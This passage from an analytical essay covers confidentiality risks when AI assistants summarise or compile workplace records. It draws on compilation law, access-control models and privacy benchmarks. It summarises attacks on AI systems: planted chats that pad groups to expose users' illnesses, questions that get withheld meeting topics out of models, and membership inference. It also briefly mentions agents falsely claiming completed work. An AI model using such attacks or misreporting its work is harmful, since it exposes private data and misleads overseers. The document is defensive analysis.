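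Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested text summaries that relied on informal safeguards. They ran their own copy of Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Clio instructs a model to leave out personal details, groups similar chats, discards small groups and describes each remaining group in a few lines. They added 100 artificial medical chats, one at a time, to about 1,000 real ones. They then tried to work out each invented user's illness using the descriptions and the user's age, gender and one symptom.

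Their attacker could also submit chats, and so could pad a group to the minimum size with only one genuine user in it. The padding has much the same effect as the men in Dodd's case. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named an illness for 17 of the 100 users and was right every time. With the weakest of the four model families, the attacker named an illness for 65 users, with almost no errors. In a larger pool of 100,000 chats, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for only 2% of users, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. An AI auditor meant to catch such leaks passed all 163 of the revealing summaries it checked.

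Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It later reported that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover outsiders who plant chats and then read the published summaries. An office is similarly exposed wherever staff can add files to the collection that an assistant summarises.

The researchers also attacked Urania, a similar system that does use differential privacy. With Claude models and an ε of 25, when the attacker named an illness, it was correct 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. That is a real improvement, but an ε of 25 allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Even settings this loose made the summaries noticeably less useful.

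### Assistants told to keep part of a document back

Many organisations will try a simpler approach, letting an assistant read the full document but instructing it not to reveal certain parts. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keep Security! Benchmarking Security Policy Preservation in Large Language Model Contexts*, using transcripts of 219 meetings. Each test gave a model a transcript and a policy that named a confidential topic, then asked either about the topic itself or for a summary of a related discussion.

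| Model | Leaked when asked directly | Leaked when asked for a related summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.3% | 43.1% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 31.3% |

In one meeting about the design of a remote control, the policy protected a colleague's concerns about a two-sided version. A model refused to give details of those concerns, but described them in full when asked what the disagreement over the two-sided remote was about.

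The models also leaked more when requests were worded more politely. Gemini leaked in about 3% of cases when the request began "Disclose unreleased", but in 56% when the request asked what the group had discussed. The reported percentages suggest that each figure is based on only about 32 questions. Models that gave fuller answers tended to leak more, which makes sense when a good answer includes the secret. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

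Models also often miss a secret that emerges over several questions. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell when a database request would break a confidentiality rule. GPT-4o judged 86.7% of direct requests correctly, but only 50% of sequences that revealed a protected fact through totals and averages. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task judged 80% of those sequences correctly, but it wrongly refused about 16% of harmless requests, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

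Even the existence of a document can be secret, and membership inference can reveal it by working out whether the document is in the collection an assistant draws on. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) does this with ordinary-sounding questions that an assistant could answer only if it had the document. The method took 30 questions and cost less than $0.02 per document. With one false alarm in a hundred allowed, it detected about twice as many documents as earlier methods. A manager who had seen a draft of an employee's complaint could use the same approach to find out whether the employee sent it to the personnel office, even if the assistant never quoted from it.

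### Ordinary curiosity

Most employees will never build a tracker or ask 30 questions about one document, so an employer might reasonably conclude that these are problems for a census bureau and that a summary-only assistant is safe enough among colleagues.

But a question can do damage without being hostile. Dana might see that the average for packaging design has fallen and ask why. A helpful assistant with access to the payroll file could reply that a designer on 70,000 left in March. An assistant that can see only the two published pages could work out the same salary by subtraction. The summary questions that Chang and colleagues used were ordinary too. They came from an existing collection of questions about meetings, which its creators had written for research on summaries, not to extract secrets.

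The experiments cannot show how often this happens at work. Chang and colleagues chose their confidential topics from the answers to those same questions, so every question came close to confidential information. The 56.7% for GPT-4o is therefore a rate among risky questions, and the share of office questions that are risky is unknown.

The number of leaks depends heavily on the share of questions that are risky. Suppose 5,000 employees each ask five questions a day, and the assistant leaks in 56.7% of risky cases. If one question in a thousand is risky, there are about 14 leaks a day. If one in a million is risky, there is one leak roughly every 70 working days. An employer could better estimate the share by checking a sample of its own chat logs, including runs of questions from the same person, since a single answer may look harmless on its own.

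Until it has done that, Dana's employer could give the assistant the published salary pages but not the payroll file. Dana could still ask what a figure means or how two teams compare, but the assistant could not draw on any record that the pages leave out. It could, however, subtract April's figures from March's, so the payroll office would have to compare each new page with the old ones before publishing it.

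## When harmless items add up to a secret

The payroll office can compare April's salary page with March's because it wrote both. Four records point to a merger at Dana's company, but nobody can compare them that way because a travel clerk, an accounts clerk, a receptionist and the IT desk each filed only one. Each reasonably thought their own record was harmless.

A rough calculation shows how much the four records reveal together. Suppose Dana starts out giving a merger this year a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Each record multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is how many times likelier the record is if a merger is coming than if it isn't. The ratios here are invented:

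| Record | Ratio | Chance of a merger, given this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trips to Rotterdam | 3 | 3% |
| Takeover lawyers' invoice | 8 | 7% |
| Rooms for "Project Heron" | 3 | 3% |
| Request to compare email systems | 10 | 9% |
| All four | 720 | 88% |

The last row comes from multiplying the ratios:

(1/99) × 3 × 8 × 3 × 10 = 720/99, or odds of about 7.3 to 1

This assumes the records are independent apart from the merger. If the director books rooms around every trip abroad, the bookings add less evidence than the table suggests.

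A compilation is a collection that is more sensitive than any item in it. American officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether a compilation can be secret when everything in it is open.

### The American rule

The current US rule is section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that satisfies two conditions:

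- The association meets the order's usual standards for classification.
- The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

To classify information under the usual standards, an authorised official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

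The order does not apply to a manufacturer, but the merger would pass a commercial version of both tests, because early news of it could damage the company and it does not appear in any of the four records. Even a folder of 400 ordinary room bookings would fail unless the bookings together revealed something new.

The order was still in force in August 2026. That month, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

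Under the binding directive in ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), an official who combines items in a way that existing guidance already treats as secret applies that guidance. If the combination reveals something new, the official must refer it to an original classification authority, one of the limited number of people who can declare new information secret. An employee without that authority who believes they have produced a secret must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

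Every paragraph in the finished document may be marked "(U)" for unclassified even though the heading reads "Secret". The directive therefore requires clear instructions on when the paragraphs are secret in combination and when they aren't.

### A rule about a collection, or a deduction from it

Database researchers distinguish compilation, which they call aggregation, from inference. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s US government review of secure databases, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues define inference as a user working out protected information from data they are allowed to see. They follow Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989) in saying that aggregation arises when an organisation has explicitly given a collection a higher classification than its individual items. The standard example, which they also credit to Lunt, is an intelligence agency's telephone book that is classified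 as a whole although each entry is unclassified.

A clerk who photocopies the book for an outsider breaks the rule even if neither of them deduces anything from it. But Dana can deduce the merger without breaking any rule, because her employer has no rule about those four records as a group. She may also deduce it wrongly.

Most rules about large collections exist to prevent an inference, and they work badly when nobody has said which one. Ashby and colleagues ask what the telephone book rule is meant to hide. It could be the size of the agency, the strength of each department or the names of people with special skills. Ten pages might reveal a specialist's name but not the agency's size, so nobody can say how many pages are safe to copy until the agency specifies what it wants to hide.

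Some secrets are a link between two public facts. The names of a company and a government agency may both be public, while the fact that the company works for the agency is secret. A database designer can store the link in a separate, restricted table. Ashby and colleagues found no equally simple solution for large collections of the same kind of item.

Organisations keep making rules for collections of harmless items because the individual items have to circulate. Engineers need to know when a communications circuit fails, so an organisation can't sensibly keep each failure secret. But an enemy with a list of every current failure might see that the whole network depends on one remaining link.

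### Quist's keystone

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought such rules were mistaken. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) begins with what American nuclear officials called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified.

He compared a secret to a photograph cut into a jigsaw. If every piece is unclassified, an adversary can collect them all and reassemble the picture, so at least one key piece must be secret. If assembling supposedly harmless pieces reveals a secret, then someone misjudged a piece, and the remedy is to classify that piece. Classifying only the assembled picture costs money, doesn't stop the adversary and makes people take other secrets less seriously.

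Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument fails because damage does not simply add up. None of Dana's records alone takes her above 9%, but together they take her to 88%, and the harm comes from what she knows at the end. The same is true of Quist's own jigsaw, where a single piece of the photograph may show nothing.

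The keystone principle still holds despite that objection, and Dana's employer can use it. Restricting access to the request to compare email systems would lower her estimate from 88% to 42%, and restricting the invoice too would lower it to 8%. The IT and accounts staff who handle those records could keep their access, and few other people would miss it. The company could leave the travel records and room bookings open.

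It would have to find the key pieces first, though. In a later chapter, also titled *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist says that a classifier must assume an expert reader who knows all the related unclassified information. Few people inside a company resembled that reader. With an assistant, Dana comes much closer, because it can search everything she is allowed to open and can already explain why a company might hire takeover lawyers.

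The principle also helps little when every item must be shared. In the case of the failed circuits, keeping some failures secret would protect the network but prevent the engineers from repairing it.

### The missile silos

Quist's chapter recounts a puzzle that E. Smith posed in 1982 in a journal for classification specialists. Suppose the location of a single American missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. Would a list of 23 locations be classified, or a list of 498 or 499?

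If a list of 499 locations is open and a list of 500 is secret, adding the last location makes the list secret, even though that location is as harmless on its own as the first. A threshold of 23 has the same problem. It also gives people a reason to pool their lists, since 22 people with 23 different locations each could together cover all 500.

The guides that Quist criticised classified lists that were "substantially complete" but did not set a number, so a clerk had to decide whether that meant 75% or 99%. In Quist's view, the clerk was then making a new classification decision without the authority to do so. A defender of such rules could argue that even an arbitrary threshold is useful, because an attacker with 400 locations can do more harm than one with 40.

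A computer can at least count consistently what each user has seen. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argued that a database should protect specific secrets from "overdisclosure". Ashby and colleagues describe a version that records which protected items each user has seen, ignores repeats, and refuses further items once the user reaches a limit. This suits silos, although two users could still pool the items they've seen. Four records about Project Heron would count the same as any other four, so the method doesn't suit the merger.

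Quist also tried counting items that were already classified. If a Secret item does 100 times the damage of a Confidential one, then 100 different Confidential items should together be Secret. Under this rule, an employee cleared only for Confidential material who reads one report with 60 such items and another with 50 different ones now holds Secret information she isn't cleared for, although she was entitled to read both reports. Quist thought the rule was sound in theory but unworkable in practice. An assistant would make the problem visible, because it could put all 110 items into a single summary.

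### What the courts accepted

American courts have been more willing than Quist to accept secret compilations. He discusses several cases in which people requested government records under the Freedom of Information Act.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the full set, noting that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early and would have refused the requests.

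The appeals court reversed the decision. It deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation, relied on sworn statements by three generals that the information had always been classified, and accepted that the full set had an "added factor" of sensitivity. The added factor did not convince Quist. The generals said the ratings revealed the Army's combat potential, but a reader could deduce that from the ratings themselves. Soon after refusing the reporter, the Army had also rewritten its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential. Quist recommended this remedy, which removed the need for a rule about the whole set.

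*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned bulletins that listed defence research reports. The department classified the bulletins as compilations. The appeals court accepted that it could, but sent the case back to the trial court, partly to find out whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue that public libraries held. If they did, an adversary could assemble much of the same list in a library. Before the trial court reconsidered the case, the department replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The committee asked for the old bulletins with the same cuts, and the trial court refused.

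In the 1978 case *Halperin v. National Security Council*, the council refused to release the unclassified titles of its policy studies because their dates and sequence would show foreign analysts what worried the president and when. The court agreed, but left open a later request for the same titles in scrambled order. Quist counted the dates as information that the compiler had added. Assistants raise a similar risk because they will readily turn scattered records into a timeline.

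Lawyers call the reasoning behind such decisions the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. The comparison is a fair description of how analysts work, but it is hard to limit as a reason for secrecy, because almost any piece might matter to someone, and only the agency claims to know what the pieces would reveal together.

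Both officials and outside critics have objected to extending the idea. In 1956, a committee set up by the US defence secretary called classifying compiled open data an "attempt to do the impossible". In 2008, the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilations because of the large volume of data on its networks. The Federation of American Scientists responded that the practice lends itself to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

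### Work as a reason for secrecy

Another argument for protecting compilations is that publishing one could save an adversary a great deal of work, even if it reveals nothing new. Quist considered a rule that would classify a compilation if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about the same effort to reproduce it. A possible threshold was 15 person-years, which officials had used as a guideline when declassifying Manhattan Project research.

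He rejected the rule for two reasons. First, the accepted practice of protecting laborious research covers work that needs scientific expertise, but a clerk can assemble a list. Second, in copyright and trade secret law, most American courts did not protect a collection of public facts just because someone had worked hard on it.

Neither reason is as strong as the keystone principle. Fifteen years of clerical work is a real obstacle for an adversary, even if no scientist is involved. Copyright law disregards drudgery because it exists to reward authors, which has little bearing on whether drudgery slows down an enemy.

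A better reason is that assistants may make compiling much faster. At 1,800 hours a year, 15 person-years is 27,000 hours of work. If an adversary has the same open items and an assistant that can compile them in a minute, keeping the finished list secret delays that adversary by only a minute. The compilation would then fail the proposed rule's test, because reproducing it would no longer take substantial effort.

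The argument still has some force when the adversary doesn't have the items. A competitor can't search the manufacturer's travel records, so a leaked paragraph about the merger would give it information it might never get from public sources. Keeping the paragraph secret then matters a lot, even if the assistant wrote it quickly.

Inside the company, by contrast, the effort of compiling the four records was one reason they could safely stay open, much as practical obscurity protected the board paper. So when compiling becomes easy, there is less reason to guard a list because it was hard to make. There is also more reason to reconsider whether the items on it should stay open.

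### Answers that no classifier has reviewed

An assistant's answer is a compilation made on request. The user's question determines what goes into it, so nobody could have reviewed that combination beforehand. Nobody could review every possible combination either. Dana's 40,000 documents form about 800 million pairs, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need 25 years, working nonstop. Even that would cover only pairs, and it took four documents to reveal the merger.

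It is also unclear which of Quist's categories an assistant's answer belongs to. His ban on secret compilations covers only compilations that arrange existing facts, such as a table of road distances or an alphabetical directory. If an expert chose the reliable figures or added a judgement, the result contains new information, which may itself be secret.

Suppose Dana asks for a list of documents that mention Project Heron. The assistant arranges what it finds, as a clerk would. If she asks why the finance director keeps going to Rotterdam, it may pick four records out of 40,000 and suggest that the reason is a merger. Choosing those four takes the kind of judgement that Quist expected from an expert. Under his rules, the list would stay open and the explanation could be secret, even though Dana has the same permissions and waits a few seconds in both cases.

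ISOO's directive covers documents that a computer generates from a database query. If the system can determine the document's correct classification, it must display that classification. Otherwise the document takes the highest classification in the database, with a warning that some of its content may be less sensitive and that nobody may use the document as a source for classifying others. This rule is cautious, but if an office assistant marked every answer "Confidential" because one file in its index was confidential, users would soon learn to ignore the marking. Like an inherited label, the rule also fails to protect a secret merger when the records that reveal it are all open.

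Ashby and colleagues discuss a stricter option, in which most users can't write their own queries and must choose from a fixed set whose results a security officer can examine in advance. An assistant restricted this way would lose most of its usefulness.

The Pentagon was considering the same problem in early 2024. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that an audience member at a defence conference asked Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, about models that combine unclassified data and accidentally reveal something classified. Lugo had already heard the question about five times that day. He could not yet officially call it a problem, but he was fairly confident that it was one in theory, because people could already combine open data this way and a model does it faster and with far more material.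 His example was a series of small operational details that together show where a unit will be and when. His team was writing a classification guide for language models and supporting work on one for the wider government.

Lugo also raised the problem that people may not be able to trust what the model produces. Someone reviewing a human analyst's report for classification can ask how the analyst reached the conclusion. A model might combine the Rotterdam trips with the wrong invoice and infer a merger that nobody has planned. Dana could not tell this error from a correct deduction, and if she repeated it, the company might have to deny a rumour.

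American intelligence law has a related gap. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that its rules assume information comes in separate records that an agency can tag, search for and delete. The rules mainly protect Americans' personal information, and Feldman does not discuss compilations. He is concerned about interim guidance from November 2024 that requires an agency to follow rules written for databases when it trains a model further on covered data. Such training changes the model's numerical weights and leaves no stored copy of the documents, so an agency that later had to delete one document might have to discard the entire model.

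Feldman finds the law easier to apply when a model looks up documents in a separate database, as office assistants do, because each document remains a record with its own restrictions. That separation doesn't help with compilations, because the model can combine all four of Dana's records in its context even if each record keeps its correct permissions.

Feldman's proposed remedy is more useful here. He wants compliance to depend on "what the user sees" rather than on what influenced the model's weights. For an office assistant, this would mean judging the paragraph about the merger as well as the permissions on its sources. Something would still have to recognise that the paragraph is sensitive, which models often fail to do when a secret emerges only from a combination of items.

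Official guidance has not kept up with adoption. Feldman notes that the intelligence guidance was supposed to be reviewed every six months, but no revision has been published. Meanwhile, a presidential memo in June 2026 pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Starting from the secret

A company can't check 800 million pairs of documents, but it has only a few plans as sensitive as a merger. The people who know about the merger can begin with that secret and ask what would reveal it. Ashby and colleagues likewise recommend that an organisation decide what it needs to protect before it writes any rule about collections.

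At Dana's company, the merger team could list the records its work produces, such as invoices, bookings, travel and IT requests, and restrict the ones that reveal the most. A team member could then test the assistant from an ordinary account, as with the redacted report. The test should include innocent questions, since Dana is more likely to ask why the meeting rooms are always full than whether the company is about to merge.

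The team might prefer to leave the records alone and have the assistant refuse to combine them. That would stop some accidental discoveries. But the trial court's point in the Army case applies here too, because Dana could ask about each record separately and combine the answers herself. She would have little reason to do that unless she was already curious, but a refusal might make her curious.

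The US National Security Agency's *Inference and Cover Stories* describes how leaving a plane's cargo blank in a database may make people without clearance more interested in the flight, so an agency might record a cargo of weapons as food. An employer can hardly let its assistant tell staff similar lies. If the employer restricted the invoice and the IT request, the assistant would not find them for Dana, so it would not have to choose between refusing and lying. The bookings for Project Heron would still be visible, and a code name attracts attention. The receptionist could have booked the rooms in the finance director's name, which would have been accurate and attracted much less attention.

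## Need-to-know: the right person, purpose and audience

If the merger team restricts the lawyers' invoice and the IT request, someone still has to process them. Need-to-know is the traditional rule for deciding who should, and it applies to everyone, however senior or trustworthy.

The Obama administration's order on classified information defines need-to-know as "a determination" that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out, or help with, a lawful and authorised government function. So someone has to decide whether the recipient's task requires that specific information.

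Clearance is separate from need-to-know. Under the order, a person may have access to classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. An officer with Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to browse Top Secret files. Agencies may waive the need-to-know condition for historians and former presidents. For some information from foreign governments, they may also give access to people who have a need-to-know but no clearance.

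Need-to-know also differs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives each user the fewest privileges the job requires. An administrator sets these privileges in advance, for the whole job. Dana might have to renew any of 300 supplier contracts, so least privilege lets her open all 300. This week she is renewing only one. If she also reads the security firm's contract because her brother-in-law works there, she is within least privilege but has no need to know.

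### The judgement that colleagues supplied

Lampson's table cannot represent this difference. Each cell A[p, x] corresponds to a person and an item, but need-to-know also depends on the task, which the table does not include.

People used to make up for that. A records clerk could ask what a file was for before handing it over, and a colleague could decide how much of it to pass on. Dana has a good reason to ask about Leeds, because if the warehouse closes in the autumn, she shouldn't order a year's packaging for it. But she only needs to know how much to order, not what the board is considering. A manager who had read the board paper could tell her to sign for six months instead of twelve, without telling her why.

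These human gatekeepers were often slow, and some favoured their friends or refused to help a rival department. Need-to-know was never meant to encourage this behaviour, and the order also tells agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions.

When Dana asks an assistant a question, nobody asks why she wants to know. Her employer could require a stated purpose with every question, but the access check couldn't easily verify it, and staff would soon learn which phrases it accepts. A record of stated purposes could still be useful later, if someone had to explain why they had searched for a colleague's sick leave.

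### The Chinese Wall

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall model, in which a person's permissions depend on what they have already read. They had in mind consultants and analysts whose firms advise competing companies. The model groups files by client, and groups clients into classes of competitors. Person p may read item x only if, for every item y that p has already read:

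client(y) = client(x), or class(y) ≠ class(x)

Suppose a consultancy advises two oil companies, Northfield and Seaborne, and a bank. Priya has just joined and may open any client's files. Once she reads Northfield's drilling plans, she may still open Northfield's and the bank's files, but not Seaborne's. Her colleague Tom started with the same permissions but read Seaborne's files first, so he can't open Northfield's.

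Brewer and Nash also restricted writing. If Priya could describe Northfield's plans in a report in the bank's folder, Tom could read them there without opening a Northfield file. The model therefore stops her from writing to one client's files while she can read another's, unless the other client's information is disguised so that nobody can identify the company. This rule covers derived text, which most access lists don't, but it is so strict that Priya can't write to either client's files once she has read both.

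An assistant complicates the model because one question can search every client's files at once. If Priya first asks what oil companies pay for drilling rigs, the search may return passages about both companies. The system would have to apply the rule to each passage in turn, so she would be allowed to read about the company that ranked higher in the results and permanently barred from reading about the other. It would be better to make her choose a client before she searches.

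The Chinese Wall captures a person's history but not their purpose. Priya could read everything about Northfield out of curiosity without breaking it.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) comes closer to what a thoughtful colleague considers. It treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, rather than whether the information is secret. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, list five elements that describe a flow. Suppose Martin tells his manager that he needs an operation, so that she can arrange cover:

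| Element | In this example | Does an access list record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Martin | No |
| Recipient | His manager | Yes, if she can open the item |
| Subject | Martin | No |
| Kind of information | His health | Only if someone has added a suitable label |
| Terms of sharing | In confidence, to arrange cover | No |

Changing any one element can make the flow inappropriate. Martin would probably object if his manager told Dana about the operation, or considered it when deciding Martin's bonus. In the bonus case, the manager learns nothing new, so an access list would show nothing wrong.

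The theory is useful for finding the right questions, but it doesn't provide the answers. Office norms are mostly unwritten, and colleagues may disagree about them, such as whether a team should know why someone is away. Nissenbaum developed the theory for personal information, but researchers now also apply it to company secrets such as negotiating positions. In those cases there may be no person whose privacy is at stake, and the employer can set the norm itself.

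### An assistant that answers in front of others

Channel Agent, the Teams assistant, checks only the asker's rights, but others in the conversation can also read its answer. According to Microsoft's set-up guide, if other people in the conversation lack access to a file, or the agent cannot determine whether they have it, the agent asks the user whether to share the answer and lets the user review it first. The exposure is also limited because the agent uses only files in the channel's own SharePoint folder, which members can normally open anyway. The problem arises mainly when someone has encrypted or restricted a file separately. Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works* adds that the agent is unavailable in private channels and doesn't function in channels with guests.

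Suppose Omar, the head of purchasing, asks the agent in a channel of twelve people which packaging bid scored highest. The scores are in an encrypted file that only he and two others can open. The agent warns him, and he agrees to share the answer. One of the nine members who can't open the file used to work for a losing bidder and still has friends there.

An argument for this design is that Omar could always have told the channel himself. He knows its members better than any software does, and the agent has prompted him to think before sharing. But he is in a hurry for the answer, and he may have forgotten who joined last spring. A warning that named the nine people without access would give him a much better chance of noticing the problem.

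The agent handles meetings more loosely. It summarises a meeting from the transcript and gives users 24 hours to approve or reject the summary. If nobody responds, it adds the summary to its knowledge and can use it to answer questions from channel members who did not attend and cannot open the transcript. Users can remove the summary later, but not the answers that people have already read. Under the American order, need-to-know requires someone to make a decision, whereas the agent can pass information to new people because nobody made one.

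Channel Agent also does not support information barriers, Microsoft's closest equivalent to a Chinese Wall. These barriers can stop people in separated departments from joining the same team, chatting or reading each other's channels. A bank might use them to keep traders away from staff who advise on takeovers. Microsoft warns that the agent may gather and share information across them, which in Brewer and Nash's terms means it can read on one side of the wall and write on the other.

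The people who read an answer may not belong to the channel. Members can add the agent to other meetings and group chats. Microsoft's *How to get answers to questions using Channel Agent* says that people outside the channel cannot ask the agent questions there but can see other people's questions and the replies. According to the set-up guide, the agent asks the user for permission before it shares information in those meetings and chats.

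Microsoft's set-up guide says a DLP rule can keep the agent from using a file, but its compliance guidance says it cannot, and its page on the agent's security features lists only message scanning as supported. An administrator should assume the rule does not work until a test shows otherwise. The support pages also still call the agent a public preview, although Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) reported in January that the rollout should be complete. By default, Teams adds the agent to each new channel that an eligible user creates, so an organisation may have many of these agents that nobody asked for.

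### Tests of models' judgement

Several recent benchmarks test whether models can judge for themselves what to share. (Tests of whether models obey explicit rules about roles are a separate matter.) They use invented people and companies:

- Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models an average of 147 remembered facts about each of ten people, then asked for messages to recipients such as a loan officer or a landlord. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.
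- Fu and colleagues wrote 125 office tasks. In each, an assistant searched simulated mail, chats and meeting notes, which usually contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not receive.
- Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, set 936 tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They tested 12 agents, each a model combined with the software that lets it use tools.
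- Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 models three times on 41 tasks in a company simulated by a commercial product. Code flagged possible violations, and a person checked each one.

| Benchmark | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Facts that leaked at least once, over all tasks and five attempts at each | 15–69% |
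| Fu and colleagues | Tasks in which at least one sensitive item reached the recipient | 16–51% |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a leak, on the first attempt | 32–94% |
| Sadon and colleagues | Answered runs that sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, all models together | 11% |

None of these figures measures how often ordinary office questions cause leaks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Their rates are useful for comparing agents, but far too high as estimates for everyday work. The 11% found by Sadon and colleagues may be too low as a measure of judgement about sharing, because many of their tasks tested other faults, such as false claims about completed work.

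The correct answers are also open to dispute. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5, one of the models they tested, decide which facts were inappropriate from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and kept only the clear cases. When Fu and colleagues asked people to check their labels, agreement ranged from 82.5% to 95%, so some of the recorded mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion.

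The benchmarks still agree on several weaknesses. One is that models protect obviously sensitive information much better than information that is sensitive only in context. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, a category which would include the finance director's trips to Rotterdam.

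Unlike access lists, models also judge the same case differently from one attempt to the next, so a user who is refused once may get the answer by asking again. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of a person's facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. With five attempts at each task, the figure reached 25.1%. Among the newer agents, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked least on the first attempt, in 32.5% of tasks, but over five attempts it leaked at least once in 46% of tasks.

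Leaks also depend on the recipient and the wording of the request. Fu and colleagues found more leaks in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally fewer in messages to outsiders. Models seem to recognise the boundary around a company better than the boundaries inside it, which need-to-know depends on. Two kinds of request that employees often make also led GPT-5 to leak more. In the first, users stressed that a task was important and asked the model to be thorough. In the second, they also listed useful sources without checking them for sensitive content, and the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled.

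Telling a model to be careful helps only a little. In the office benchmark, GPT-5 disclosed sensitive information in 27.8% of tasks. A general instruction to withhold such information reduced this to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of needed items that GPT-5 passed on from 93% to 81%. When told to consider the sender, the recipient and each item, GPT-5 disclosed sensitive information in 22.1% of tasks and passed on 85% of the needed items.

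Training may work better. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) highlights research in which training on only 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate sharing without making models worse at their tasks. But other training can increase such sharing. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model trained to be more helpful may reveal private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An employer that customises its assistant should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

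More useful models often leaked more, but this may not be inevitable. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate in the office benchmark but passed on only 53% of what recipients needed. The agent that leaked least in Guo and colleagues' tests several months later still completed 97% of its tasks.

### Who should decide

A strict reading of need-to-know would require a person to approve every answer. If Dana's 5,000 colleagues each ask five questions a day, and each approval takes 30 seconds, the work comes to:

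25,000 × 30 seconds = 750,000 seconds ≈ 208 hours a day

That review would be full-time work for 26 people, and by the second week they would approve nearly everything, because nearly all of it would be harmless. The benchmarks compare models with one another rather than with employees, who also send things to the wrong people. An assistant that catches some inappropriate answers is an improvement on an access list, which catches none.

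But an assistant lacks some of the facts it would need to replace human judgement. It may not know that Dana's manager put her on the Leeds project this morning in a conversation by the lift. It also can't tell whether the purpose she gives is true. A human gatekeeper can't always tell either, but can call her manager and is accountable for the decision.

The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. If an assistant wrongly withholds a file that Dana may open, she loses a few minutes and can ask the file's owner. If it wrongly reveals a merger, nobody can undo that. An employer could therefore let the assistant use its judgement to withhold information that the access list allows, but never to release information that the list forbids. Even a model that misses a quarter of inappropriate disclosures would then make the existing permissions safer, as long as it didn't refuse so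 often that people stopped using it and nobody loosened the permissions because the assistant seemed careful.

People would decide the few cases that matter most. These include answers that would reach someone who cannot open their sources, and questions about a subject that a named person has asked to control, such as the merger. A system can detect the first case by working out who is permitted to read the answer. If one question in a thousand met either condition, people would make 25 decisions a day, taking about two hours in total at five minutes each, spread over several people. Where possible, the information's owner should decide, because they know why it is restricted. Channel Agent instead leaves the choice to the person who wants the answer.

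Dana's employer could apply this to Leeds by having the assistant refer every question about a site's future to the head of logistics. Because it would do this even for sites with no changes planned, the referral would reveal nothing about Leeds. Dana would explain that she was ordering packaging, and the head of logistics could tell her to order enough for six months.

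## Rewriting permissions for derived text

The advice to order packaging for six months is derived text. It repeats nothing from the board paper, yet it would have been different if the board had never considered closing Leeds. The paper's access list does not cover this advice, so the head of logistics had to judge whether Dana could have it. An assistant can give answers like this safely only if its permissions cover what it may write based on an item and who may receive the result.

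### Three proposals

An organisation could correct its old permissions without changing what they mean, add a separate right for machine processing, or set rules for what a person may learn, regardless of how they learn it.

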